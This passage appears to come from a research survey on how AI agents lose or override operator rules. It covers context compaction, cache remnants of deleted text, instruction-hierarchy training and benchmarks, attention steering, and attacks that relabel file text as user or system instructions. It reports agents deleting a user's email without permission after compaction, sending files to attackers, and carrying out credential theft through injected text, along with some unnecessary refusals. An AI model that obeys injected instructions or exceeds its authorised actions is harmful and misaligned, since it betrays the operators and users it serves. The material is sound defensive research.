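The summariser affects how often rules are broken more than the agent does, but both matter. GLM's perfect score in the main experiment evidently came from its careful summaries, since it broke the rule in half the runs when it worked from another model's. Chen concludes that violations follow the summariser and not the agent, but DeepSeek broke the rules almost three times as often as Claude when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries.

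The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule arrives. Chen delivered the same rules through four channels and then compacted the session. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool. They didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, but that result is close to guaranteed because the test harness never compacts the system message. Operators can still protect company-wide rules by putting them there, though this doesn't help with an instruction an employee gives mid-session, such as "don't send this to finance".

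Harnesses also differ in how they shorten a session. Keeping only the most recent messages led to violations in 38% of episodes, and ordinary summarising in 26%. Keeping the oldest and newest messages and dropping the middle led to none, because the rule was among the oldest. As Chen cut the summary length limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

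Shah and Kathrotia suggest that rules are lost when the context is rewritten, but not when it is merely shortened. They cite a study in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising, but that study measured how many programming tasks the agents solved, and both methods left the original instructions in place. In Chen's tests, cutting old messages without rewriting anything was the worst method. Keeping a rule seems to depend on whether the harness exempts the text that holds it from being cut or rewritten.

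The problem also appears outside Chen's harness. With a summarising memory built in LangGraph, a common framework for agents, DeepSeek's violation rate rose from zero to 65%. With LangMem's official summarising component, the rate was 95% for DeepSeek and 70% for GLM. A component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages produced violations in every run. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

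An outsider can make the loss more likely by supplying text for the agent to read. Chen tried two types of attack, one that adds bulk and one that gives the summariser instructions. Averaged over the seven models, they led to violations in 26% and 28% of episodes respectively, no more than compaction alone. But some results did change. GLM, for example, had previously kept the rule every time but broke it in 22% of episodes under the second attack. When Chen used the most effective of six versions of that attack against each of three models, violations of the company-specific rules reached 65% for Claude, 85% for GLM and 100% for DeepSeek. Part of this effect came from the long document that carried the attack, which led to violations in 40% of Claude's runs even without any instruction to the summariser.

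### Constraint Pinning and the forged update

Chen's remedy, Constraint Pinning, has the harness restore each rule word for word after every compaction, then check that the context still contains the rule's substance. In the main experiment, this brought violations to 0% for all seven models, with and without the two basic attacks. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a session long enough for a typical harness to compact.

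An agent that refused everything would also score 0%, so Chen tested permitted versions of the same actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. With pinning, three models completed 99% of 84 permitted actions. They completed 90% when the rule was present but not pinned in an uncompacted session, perhaps because a rule set apart from the conversation is easier to apply exactly.

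Pinning also prevented more violations than a prompt that marks outside text as untrusted. With that prompt, the violation rate stayed at 43%, about the same as with no defence, because the warning can't restore a rule missing from the summary. Where the operator could put the rule in the preserved system message, doing so worked as well as pinning.

Pinning was less effective against false claims that the rule had changed. Violations stayed at 2% when the claim arrived in a tool result that the harness then summarised. They rose from 0% to 17% when the claim was presented as an official operator update and was among the recent messages, which the harness had not yet summarised. Chen then added a stronger label to the pinned rule, stating that the operator had pinned it and that neither conversation nor tool output could override it, and violations fell to 10%. Each condition had 60 runs,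 so this was a drop from about ten violations to six, and the label may have helped less than the percentages suggest.

The context contained the exact wording of the rule throughout, but it also contained the forged update, and both were text. A forger can write anything a genuine operator could write to prove their identity, and can contradict a label on the pinned rule because the label is also text. Chen therefore concludes that operators need a trusted out-of-band channel for changing rules.

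Such a channel doesn't stop the model from reading the forged update and treating it as genuine, so the harness still needs to check actions against the stored rule. Chen's tests didn't include this check, although code could have enforced several of the rules, including those on email domains and spending limits.

### A missing rule and a forbidden action

Every session in Chen's benchmark ended with a request for the forbidden action. Santos-Grueiro first measured how rules get lost, then looked at what happens when nobody requests that action.

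For that measurement he replayed recorded sessions from AutoGen and from OpenHands, a programming agent. He placed a rule either in protected system state or in an early message of the ordinary history. He then varied the pressure on the context:

ρ = tokens of competing text ÷ tokens of space for it

In the protected position, the rule survived in every replay, even with three times as much text as would fit. In the ordinary history, its survival depended on the software. One AutoGen component kept it in 15% of replays at ρ = 0.5 and in none at 0.75 or above. Two OpenHands components always kept it up to ρ = 0.75, but from ρ = 1, one always deleted it and the other always weakened it. Some components kept the rule at any pressure, but only by exceeding their limit.

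The replays created the pressure artificially. In the original sessions, ρ never rose above 0.044 for AutoGen or 0.113 for OpenHands, so those agents had ample room and would not have lost anything. The replays show where a rule is safe under pressure, but not how often real systems come under it.

Santos-Grueiro then gave five models neutral requests, such as finishing a maintenance task, with a dangerous tool available. In 90 trials, no model proposed an unsafe action. The models completed the task safely in 60 trials, produced unusable output in 21 and refused unnecessarily in 9. He concludes only that a missing rule doesn't by itself show that a model will behave unsafely.

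The result is weaker than "0 of 90" sounds. The rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of the trials. If those 20 are independent, a true rate of unsafe proposals as high as 14% would still produce none about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Moreover, the tool descriptions in all 90 trials contained hints about the rule, so the models still had some of its information after losing its text.

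In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that an agent can act unsafely even after a neutral request. Prompted by a reported case in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's email, they asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest messages for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. After compaction at 100,000 tokens, they sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email afterwards in 30 of them.

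The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions and lost it in 75. Deletions occurred in 2 of the 25 (8%) and 28 of the 75 (37%). The 37% rate is almost the same as Chen's 38%, although here nobody requested the forbidden action after compaction. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, the summary itself encouraged deletion by leaving out the instruction to wait and describing the task as deleting promotional mail and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

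That second error limits what pinning can do. The researchers kept the same summaries and repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, so the model received both the rule and a description of the task that contradicted it. The agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions.

Together, the experiments suggest that losing a rule is dangerous when something else in the context encourages the model to take the forbidden action and nothing discourages it. In the office, a summary containing the instruction "forward the correspondence to the supplier's accountant" could have this effect even if the supplier meant no harm.

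The central step in both Constraint Pinning and Santos-Grueiro's design is to keep the exact wording of the rules out of reach of compaction. Pinning restores every rule each time, while Santos-Grueiro's harness selects the rules that the available tools could make relevant. Chen showed that a pinned rule still works among 15 irrelevant ones, but did not test a set of rules too large for its space. Santos-Grueiro ran 48 such overload tests. Pinning without a preflight test called the model with some rules missing in 25 cases. With the preflight test, the harness stopped in those 25 cases and never continued with an incomplete set. His fuller design, ControlCapsule, stopped slightly more often, in 27 cases, because its format takes up more room.

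Santos-Grueiro's design also checks each proposed action, which would catch the email that a forged update led the model to send. Chen's evidence on behaviour is better because it shows agents breaking a rule when it disappears and obeying it again when it returns, whereas Santos-Grueiro's results on placement cover only what the context contains. One harness could easily combine pinned wording, a preflight test and an action check, but neither paper tests this.

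### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Estimates of how many rules survive a compaction vary widely. In the main experiment of *Lost in Context Compaction*, summaries kept 17% of users' constraints on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined real programming sessions and found that summaries kept 81%. The studies counted different things under different conditions.

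| | Wang and colleagues | Salle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 15 written by the researchers | 269 given by users in 44 sessions |
| Position | In the first user message | Wherever the user gave them |
| Surrounding text | Recorded conversations and agent sessions, many of them joined together, about 100,000 tokens | The rest of the same session |
| Source of the summaries | Mainly open-weight models, plus two methods without a large language model | Claude Code |
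| Kept | 17% | 81% |

The models used account for some of the gap. Wang and colleagues included two methods that use no large language model, one of which keeps only the last five turns, and both retained almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini, which they tested on longer contexts of 220,000 tokens, did best, but its results ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the material around the constraint, so a better model would not fully solve the problem.

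Constraints were hardest to keep when the context was least coherent. In one set of tests, the researchers filled the context with an average of 128 separate chat conversations, and open-weight models kept hardly any constraints. The researchers joined conversations on similar topics, but summarisers may still have dropped remarks from the first conversation because they had little bearing on later ones. Length also mattered, and in contexts of only 10,000 tokens the better summarisers kept about 90% of the constraints on one dataset.

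More than a third of the 269 constraints that Salle and colleagues counted described features the user wanted built, and summaries retained 94% of those. Such constraints are easy to keep because they are part of the task, and the agent can often recover them from the files it has already written. Wang and colleagues studied only constraints on how an agent does its work, which can disappear while the task stays the same. The closest equivalents in the programming sessions were instructions about how to work and instructions about what to leave alone, and summaries kept 64% and 63% of these, respectively. These rates are a better guide than the 81% figure to whether a summary would keep the office assistant's email rule, which prohibits an action.

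The artificial contexts don't fully explain the large difference that remains. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software reports, using the unaltered sessions of the agents that worked on those reports. No summariser kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Since this was programming work with genuine constraints, the remaining difference probably has more to do with the summarisers, or with how each study chose its constraints, than with the subject of the sessions. Neither study varied these factors separately, so how much each contributes is still unknown.

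Both studies used models as judges. When Salle and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the proportion of constraints judged to be kept fell from 81% to 75.5%, and the two judges disagreed on 30 of the 269 constraints. That uncertainty is small compared with the difference between the studies.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, one summariser's retention of constraints rose from 24% to 38% when users presented them as important, and repeating them also helped. A separate extractor was much more effective: a small model read only the user's messages and copied any constraints into a list, which the harness attached to each summary. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the constraints. A model choosing between an action that respected the constraint and one that didn't chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, little better than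 guessing.

Constraint Pinning depends on this extractor, because a harness can only pin the rules that the extractor identifies. An error rate of 5 to 10% would leave some rules unprotected even if the harness restored all the others. Rules that an administrator enters directly into a protected tier avoid this problem.

### Losses over repeated compactions

A long session may go through many compactions, and each summary is based on the one before. Suppose that a rule has an 81% chance of surviving each time, regardless of what happened earlier. Its chance of surviving five compactions is

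0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35

or about 35%. At the 64% that Salle and colleagues found for instructions about how to work, it would be about 11%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If some rules always survived because they were short and prominent, and the rest disappeared at the first compaction, 81% would remain after five compactions. Real sessions should fall between these extremes.

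Salle and colleagues measured how many rules agents lost over repeated summaries on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The first message gives three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The instructions for writing summaries explicitly required agents to preserve constraints. On average, the first summary still omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, the fifteenth 2.41 and the thirtieth 2.65.

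About 69% of the rules remained after one compaction and 36% after ten. If every compaction had removed rules at the same rate as the first, only about 3% would have remained after ten, so the rules that survived early compactions were less likely to be lost in later ones.

The averages also mix models that behave very differently. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules and never omitted all three. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73, and 80% contained none of the rules. At the lowest compaction threshold, Codex also compacted about 28 times per run, compared with about five for Opus. The later points in the series must therefore come largely from models that omit more rules, which probably makes the decline look steeper than it was for any single model.

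An operator watching only the agents' scores might not have noticed any of this. Benchmark scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the researchers varied the threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The agents could find the state of their work in their files, but the rules existed only in the context.

It is less clear that losing the rules made the agents cheat. Salle and colleagues state in their main text that cheating began before the first compaction, which would rule out lost rules as its cause. Their timings support this for Claude Opus 4.6, where 10 of the 12 runs with violations broke a rule before any compaction, usually within about the first 30 steps. But only 1 of 11 such runs by GPT-5.4 and none of 10 by GPT-5.3-Codex broke a rule before the first compaction, and most broke one after a summary had dropped it. These models dropped most rules at nearly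 every compaction, however, so almost any later violation would have come after the rule was dropped, whatever its cause.

A more careful comparison left out runs in which an agent had already broken a rule and assessed each rule between one compaction and the next. Agents broke dropped rules in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and retained rules in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the real programming sessions, they broke 7 of 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 retained ones (19%). Both differences are in the direction expected from Chen's results, but either could be due to chance.

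The 0.6% for dropped rules on ProgramBench is far below Chen's 38%, probably in part because Chen ended every session with a request for the forbidden action. In the programming sessions, half of the dropped constraints never came up again. Chen's experiment is better evidence that deletion can cause a violation, while Salle and colleagues' work better indicates how rarely this may happen in a given stretch of ordinary work.

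### Deleted text that still affects the model

The opposite failure can also occur, where text that the harness has deleted keeps influencing the model. A server can store the intermediate results it computed for earlier tokens, called the key/value cache, to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each reply. If the harness removes a message from its own record but the server keeps the cache for that session, the model still uses the removed message.

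*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested agents that try out a step and then reject it. The rejected step contained an attacker's text, and the harness deleted the step from the conversation. The agent later had to decide where to deliver a sensitive file. The test covered 63 cases, combining seven open-weight models, three sources of attacker text and three levels of forcefulness. The request to the model no longer contained the attacker's text in any case, but the agent still sent the file to the attacker in 25 of them.

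Rebuilding the cache from the remaining conversation reduced this to 0 of 63. The researchers also replaced only the attacker's words in the cached text with the same number of neutral ones. All 25 failures disappeared, so the deleted words had caused them rather than the length of the cached text. Even text that named a recipient without giving any command caused the failure in 7 of 21 cases.

Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B each sent the file to the attacker in all nine of their cases, while three models never did. The largest model tested had 36 billion parameters, and the researchers chose the cases themselves, so the total of 25 failures in 63 cases doesn't estimate how often the failure would occur in commercial products. It does show that the failure is real and hard to see. When Zhang and Yang used LangGraph's own function for returning to an earlier state, it correctly removed the attacker's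 text from the saved conversation, but five models still sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases. In a separate repeat of the original test on five models, an instruction to distrust rejected material reduced the failures from 25 to 14 of 45 cases. Some failures remained because nothing in the cache marks any text as rejected.

Only servers that keep a session's cache after the harness has deleted text are at risk. Many high-volume servers reuse cached results only when the new request contains exactly the same tokens, so deleted text drops out automatically. Zhang and Yang don't know how commercial providers manage their caches, and Shah and Kathrotia point out that an operator can't check a cache that the provider keeps hidden. Where the operator controls the server, the harness can rebuild the session's cache, cut it back to the last accepted message or restore an earlier copy.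 All three methods worked in every case tested.

With a protected tier, the harness's record of the context may therefore not match what the model is using. A log could show that the email rule was in place and the supplier's text had been removed, even though that text still influenced the next message. A check on the agent's actions doesn't depend on the record being right. In the experiment, the task authorised a single recipient. The delivery tool accepted any address because Zhang and Yang wanted to see what the model would choose. Code that compared the address with the authorised one would have stopped all 25 deliveries.

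## Experiments on whether models obey the protected rules

Even when a rule is stored unchanged and reaches the model word for word, the model may follow a later message instead, as in the contract case. Training can make this less likely.

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions and determines which one the model should follow when they conflict. Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024. They ranked the system message first, the user's message second and tool results third, then fine-tuned a model on invented conflicts in which the correct answer followed the higher-ranked source. OpenAI has since added a level for application developers between the system and the user. An employer building an assistant on OpenAI's models would usually write the email rule at that level, above both the employee's request and the contract.

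### Training on conflicts

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI, give the ranking an exact form. Start with every possible response and work down the levels. At each level, keep only the responses that satisfy that level's instructions, unless none would remain:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have a response in common; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Here Bᵢ₋₁ contains the responses that the higher levels allow, and Cᵢ contains those that satisfy the instructions at level i. The email rule rules out every response that sends email to an outside address. Many of the remaining responses satisfy the employee's request for a summary. None of them would satisfy the contract's instruction to forward the correspondence, so the model should ignore that instruction.

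The formula still leaves the contract some authority. If the contract said to write the summary in French, and no higher-level instruction specified a language, a French summary would satisfy the instructions at every level. Whether a model should follow the contract in such a case is a policy choice, and benchmarks differ on it.

Training a model to follow the ranking is harder than stating it. A model may fail a test because the task was too difficult, which teaches it nothing about priority. If another model grades the answers, the model in training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. It may also learn to refuse anything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues designed their procedure to avoid all of this:

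1. A language model writes a task with a simple high-priority rule, such as never revealing a certain PIN. The task has an empty slot for a lower-priority message and comes with a short Python program that grades responses.
2. The same model writes sample responses that should pass and others that should fail. The researchers keep the task only if the program sorts the samples correctly, then review it by hand.
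3. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails fills the slot. It drafts a message, tries it on the current version of the model in training, sees whether the response passed, and revises the message until it stops or uses up its attempts.
4. The model in training answers the final message several times. The program grades the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the passing kind more likely.

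The attacker model never changes, but its messages get harder to resist because it always tests them against the latest version of its target.

Some tasks discourage blanket refusal by including a harmless request that the attacker has rewritten to look forbidden. For example, the high-priority message may give a password and say that it isn't confidential, so a model fails if it refuses to reveal it. Training without these tasks raised average robustness slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the score for handling harmless requests from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness in safety-related conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%.

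Guo and colleagues applied the full procedure to GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| User contradicts the system message | 84% | 95% |
| User contradicts the developer message | 83% | 95% |
| Developer contradicts the system message | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
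| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
| Win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% with a written safety policy in the system message. Scores on science and mathematics tests hardly changed, but the chat win rate dropped, which suggests that users might like the trained model slightly less.

The perfect score on prompt injection comes from a fixed set of attacks that only OpenAI can inspect, and the gain on the public test was much smaller. People who could keep refining their messages still got the trained model to break its rules on 11.7% of the tasks they attempted.

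All the training tasks have rules that a program can check, and an operator could enforce many such rules with code instead of training. The training is valuable mainly because its effect carried over to rules that code can't check. Several of the 16 tests used a model as the judge and had little in common with the training tasks. In one, a tutor had to give hints without revealing the answer, and the score rose from 96% to 99%. An operator with a rule against giving legal advice has to rely on this carry-over because code can't check that rule.

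Training also reduced the benefit of simpler measures. Repeating the high-priority instruction after the lower-priority text made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. With the trained model, such additions brought smaller gains in robustness and larger losses in capability, and some lowered both scores.

### Scores across 32 models

In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) measured how well models from many developers keep to the ranking. All three work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. They tested 32 model configurations five times each on 2,323 conflicts. In some, the user asks the model to break a rule in the system message. In the others, the user makes an ordinary request, but a tool result also contains an instruction. The figures are the percentage of conflicts in which the model kept to the higher-priority requirement, weighted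 so that each category of rule counts equally.

| Model | User contradicts the system message | Tool result contains an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

In control tests without a conflict, the models averaged over 96%, so few of these failures come from a general inability to follow instructions. Grok resisted a persistent user much better than a hostile document, so an operator who tests an assistant only by arguing with it in the chat could badly overestimate its resistance to a hostile document like the supplier's contract.

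Compliance also depended on the type of rule. When users asked for a violation, models obeyed rules about the permitted arguments of a tool call (similar to the email rule) 91.5% of the time, bans on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, and bans on all tools only 53.2% of the time. A harness can enforce a ban on all tools by not offering the model any.

Models resisted instructions in tool results best when protecting information (80.3%) and worst when keeping the form of their answer (49.8%). They refused to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time, but more than half the time they repeated a falsehood that the tool result told them to report. The low score for form may partly reflect a strict standard. McCauley and colleagues give tool results no independent authority to issue instructions, so they can count obedience as a failure even when it doesn't interfere with the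 user's task. An assistant that answered in French because a contract told it to could fail this test and still satisfy the formula from Guo and colleagues.

Stronger wording often helped. When the system message also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, average compliance in conflicts with users rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. A stricter version scored 85.0%, but it required the model to refuse in exact words, so a model could follow the rule and still fail by using different words. A detailed warning about prompt injection raised average compliance in conflicts with tool results from 63.4% to 76.2%. With the warning, Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%. The warning seems to help only models that already have some tendency to give tool results less authority.

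Claude's perfect score comes from a fixed set of injected instructions that McCauley and colleagues did not optimise against Claude. A refusal can also count as success when the rule is a prohibition, so these percentages don't measure how often the assistant finished its task.

### Conflicts between two tasks

Training data can leave out whole types of conflict between instructions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) divides instructions into goals, which specify what to accomplish, and constraints, which restrict how it is done. In "summarise this contract in three bullet points", the summary is the goal and the three bullet points are a constraint. IH-Challenge and Nvidia's HieraSuite, another training set, contain conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but not between two goals.

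The researchers built 9,544 examples of the missing type from simple text operations. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message between two tags. The user's message tells the model to swap capital and small letters in the system message. The correct answer is the user's sentence, unchanged, between the tags. In symbols, if s is the system message, u the user's message, and T_s and T_u the operations they request, then

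correct answer = T_s(u) and wrong answer = T_u(s)

A program can calculate both answers, so nobody has to judge them. Training then makes the model favour the first answer over the second. The higher message works like a function and the lower one like its input, much as a parameterised query treats a visitor's input as data. A database guarantees this treatment, while training only makes it more likely.

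Chen and colleagues divided each model's score on tasks with a conflict by its score on the same kind of task without one. On tests of realistic conflicts, including IH-Benchmark, this ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. Adding the new examples to part of HieraSuite raised the ratio by 18.0 and 10.5 points respectively, compared with using that part alone. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points in every comparison. In one test, a code repository's description contained an instruction to run an installer. The original Qwen model tried to run it, while the trained one summarised the repository and asked first.

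Such large gains from artificial exercises suggest that the models learned something general about priority. In a few tests the ratio exceeded 100%, so a model did better with a conflict than without one. The researchers interpret this as over-defence and suggest adding training examples without conflicts. The training pairs also include no case where someone with authority wants the model to follow instructions in the lower text, as when an employee asks the assistant to work through the checklist in Anna's email. Both models are small, and the researchers didn't test them against adaptive attacks.

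### Twelve levels of privilege

Four levels are too few for many workplaces. The office assistant might receive rules from IT security, a department, a project team and another agent, all in messages of the same type. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a ranking with up to twelve levels. They put a numbered tag around each instruction and told the model to follow the one with the lower number when two conflict. Their 853 tasks involve no attacker, and all the tags are correct.

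The best of thirteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 33.2%, although both did very well on IH-Benchmark. These scores sound worse than they are, because a model passes only if it follows every winning instruction in the task. The programming tasks have six on average, and the code must also work. GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of them when it could reason at length. If it had the same independent chance p of following each of the six, and its code always worked, then

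p⁶ = 0.609, so p ≈ 0.92

A 92% chance of following each rule is respectable for formatting code, but poor for a security rule that applies to every email.

The researchers compared versions of the programming tasks with six, eight and twelve levels, keeping the number of winning instructions fixed. Accuracy fell in 11 of 12 comparisons between one version and the next one up, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 24.1 percentage points between the easiest version and the hardest. The harder versions also had more instructions in total and more conflicts, so the extra levels may not account for the whole decline. More reasoning usually helped, and GPT-5.4 passed only 15.5% of the programming tasks with its reasoning switched off.

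Models were also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. In one format, each instruction had a score, and the instruction with the higher score took priority. Zhang and colleagues changed the scores by up to three points without changing their order, so the correct answers stayed the same. For five of six models, between 8% and 17% of the results switched between pass and fail.

A harness can do much of this work for the model. If each rule is a structured record with an issuer and a priority, as in Santos-Grueiro's design, ordinary code can resolve some of the conflicts and send the model only the rules that take precedence. This works for rules the operator wrote in advance, but code can't easily detect whether a sentence in a new email conflicts with one of them.

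### Privilege marked inside the network

The markers and tags in these experiments are all text, but several designs put the mark where no text can imitate it. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Segment embeddings add a second list that depends only on where the token came from:

input = E(token) + S(source)

The word "forward" then has one representation in the email rule and another in the supplier's contract. The software around the model sets the source, so the supplier can't type anything that produces the system's version of S. ASIDE, a 2025 design, rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed angle instead of adding something to them. Kariyappa and Suh (2025) add the source signal again at intermediate layers of the network, which otherwise receive it only through the input. A model needs training to use any of these marks.

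Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, present V-Steer, which changes the computation of a finished model without retraining it. A language model contains many small units called attention heads. To help produce the next token, each head combines stored vectors from the earlier tokens:

output = Σ αₜ mₜ vₜ

Here vₜ is the value vector stored for token t, and αₜ is the weight the head gives it. In an ordinary model, mₜ is always 1. V-Steer finds the heads where the lower-priority instruction contributes more to the next token than the higher-priority one. In those heads, it sets mₜ to 3.5 for the higher-priority instruction and 0.25 for the lower-priority one. It makes this change once, before the model starts writing, so generation takes about 1% longer per token.

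On simple conflicts between the system message and the user, compliance with the system message rose from 6.8% to 83.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 10.1% to 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 14.2% to 83.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. Adding a sentence that told the model to always follow the system's constraint never raised compliance above 32%, possibly because almost the same attention heads still favoured the user's instruction.

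On IHEval, a broader benchmark, V-Steer raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B from 42.8% to 63.8%, close to the 65.2% that another team achieved by training. V-Steer was weaker on the safety tests, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.1% with it and 85.5% with the best training method in the comparison. When the system and user instructions agreed, steering lowered scores on two safety tasks by 8.6 and 7.5 points.

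The standard version requires the locations of the two conflicting instructions, but if the harness could reliably find the hidden instruction in a contract, it could delete it. A simpler version treats the whole system message as privileged and the whole user message as subordinate. With its default settings, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%, because the suppressed message also contained the question. A milder setting lowered the MMLU score by only 1.9 points and still raised compliance on the simple conflicts to 60.6%.

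That loss suggests the basic reason a mark the attacker can't type doesn't guarantee obedience. The mark reliably identifies who supplied the text, but the assistant can't summarise a contract unless the contract's words affect its output. Setting m to zero for the whole contract would remove the influence of the delivery dates and the price as well as that of the hidden instruction, and any higher value would leave all of them some influence. The network therefore has to learn to treat the contract's words as information rather than commands, and what it learns can fail on wording unlike its training examples. The theorem by Wolf and colleagues could still apply to a model with such marks, unless the marks made the forbidden behaviour impossible rather than just rare.

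A mark also strengthens any text the software assigns it to. Zeng and colleagues tested requests that models tended to favour because they came from a chief executive, an expert or a majority. When they used V-Steer to suppress those requests and boost the competing ones, the models followed the favoured requests much less often. The same method could just as easily make a model obey the supplier if the harness applied the wrong label.

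### Untrusted text in a privileged role

Some harnesses apply the wrong label. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent passes work to a second agent, sets itself a lasting goal or schedules a task for later. The harness has to build a new context for that work, and it may present text from a file as a user message or even as part of a system prompt. The model that receives this context has no record of where the text came from.

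The researchers tested six programming agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, with 13 harmful objectives such as stealing credentials or deleting a database. They first tried three known injection methods that left the injected text correctly labelled as a tool result. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi resisted every attempt, and Gemini CLI, the weakest, carried out at most 7 of the 13 objectives with any one method. The researchers then tried to make the harness relabel the text as a user's message, and all six agents carried out all 13 objectives within ten attempts each. The success rate per attempt ranged from 31.7% for Claude Code to 100% for Codex. Most attempts that failed did so because the relabelling didn't take place. When it did, the agents completed the harmful action at least 86.7% of the time.

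In one comparison, GPT-5.5 read a request in a project file to start a server that would let outsiders run commands. It inspected the server's code, recognised the danger and refused. A second agent running the same model received the same request labelled as a user's message and started the server. The second agent also did not see the suspicious file, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

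The effect on permission reviews is easier to attribute to the label. Three of the agents can use a separate model to review proposed actions. With the reviewer on, none of the ordinary injections worked on these agents, but relabelled text still achieved all 13 objectives on each. The reviewer in Codex correctly classified the server as high risk, but approved it because the user appeared to have requested it.

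This failure corrupts the labels while leaving the rules intact. Both models treated the relabelled text as they had been trained to treat a user's request, and a model with stricter training might obey it even more reliably. Text promoted to the user's level still ranks below the operator's rules. If the office assistant passed the supplier's instruction to a second agent, that agent should treat it like a request from the employee, and the email rule should still prevail. Text promoted to the system's level no longer ranks below those rules. When openly harmful instructions appeared in a system prompt, OpenCode followed them for all 13 objectives and Codex for 7. Claude Code followed none, because it treated them as unrelated to the task.

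The harness could prevent the promotion by keeping the original label when it copies or rewrites text, as Louck's design does for saved notes. CapScope's limits on delegated permissions would also restrict what the second agent could do. These tests included neither measure. An action check that compares an address with a fixed list is less vulnerable than a reviewing model, because it doesn't depend on inferring from the conversation whether anyone gave permission.

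### Prohibitions in long conversations

Models can become less obedient to a rule as a conversation grows, even when the rule remains in the context and there is no attacker or conflicting instruction. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials in which 12 models investigated a simulated computer fault. Early in each conversation, the model read a file with eight rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points or the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a long report, which simple code checked against all eight rules.

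In trials where the harness also loaded 20 extra tool descriptions, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Nemotron Super 120B and Qwen 3.5 397B showed the same pattern. Gemma 4 31B, the only other model with detailed results, broke almost no rules at any conversation length.

This matters for security because many security rules, including the email rule, are prohibitions. It also means an operator can't reliably check obedience by requiring the assistant to end every reply with a confirmation that it has followed company policy. In Gamage's trials, the required phrases kept appearing in reports that broke the prohibitions.

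The experiment differs from the office case more than its vocabulary suggests. All eight rules concern style, and nobody has measured whether bans on sending data weaken at the same rate. The model also read the rules from a file with a tool, which put them at the lowest level of the hierarchy, although the user told the model to acknowledge them. The model might follow a rule in the system message more reliably. A request for a long report also gives the model an unusually strong reason to use bullet points, whereas most requests to an office assistant give it no reason to write to an outsider.

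The cause is uncertain too. Gamage attributes the decline to each token of a rule receiving less attention weight as other text accumulates. Failures did increase with the amount of text, and the number of turns had no clear separate effect. But when Gamage replaced the extra tool descriptions with neutral ones of similar length, most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that content matters more than length. That comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, neither of which has separate results for prohibitions and requirements.

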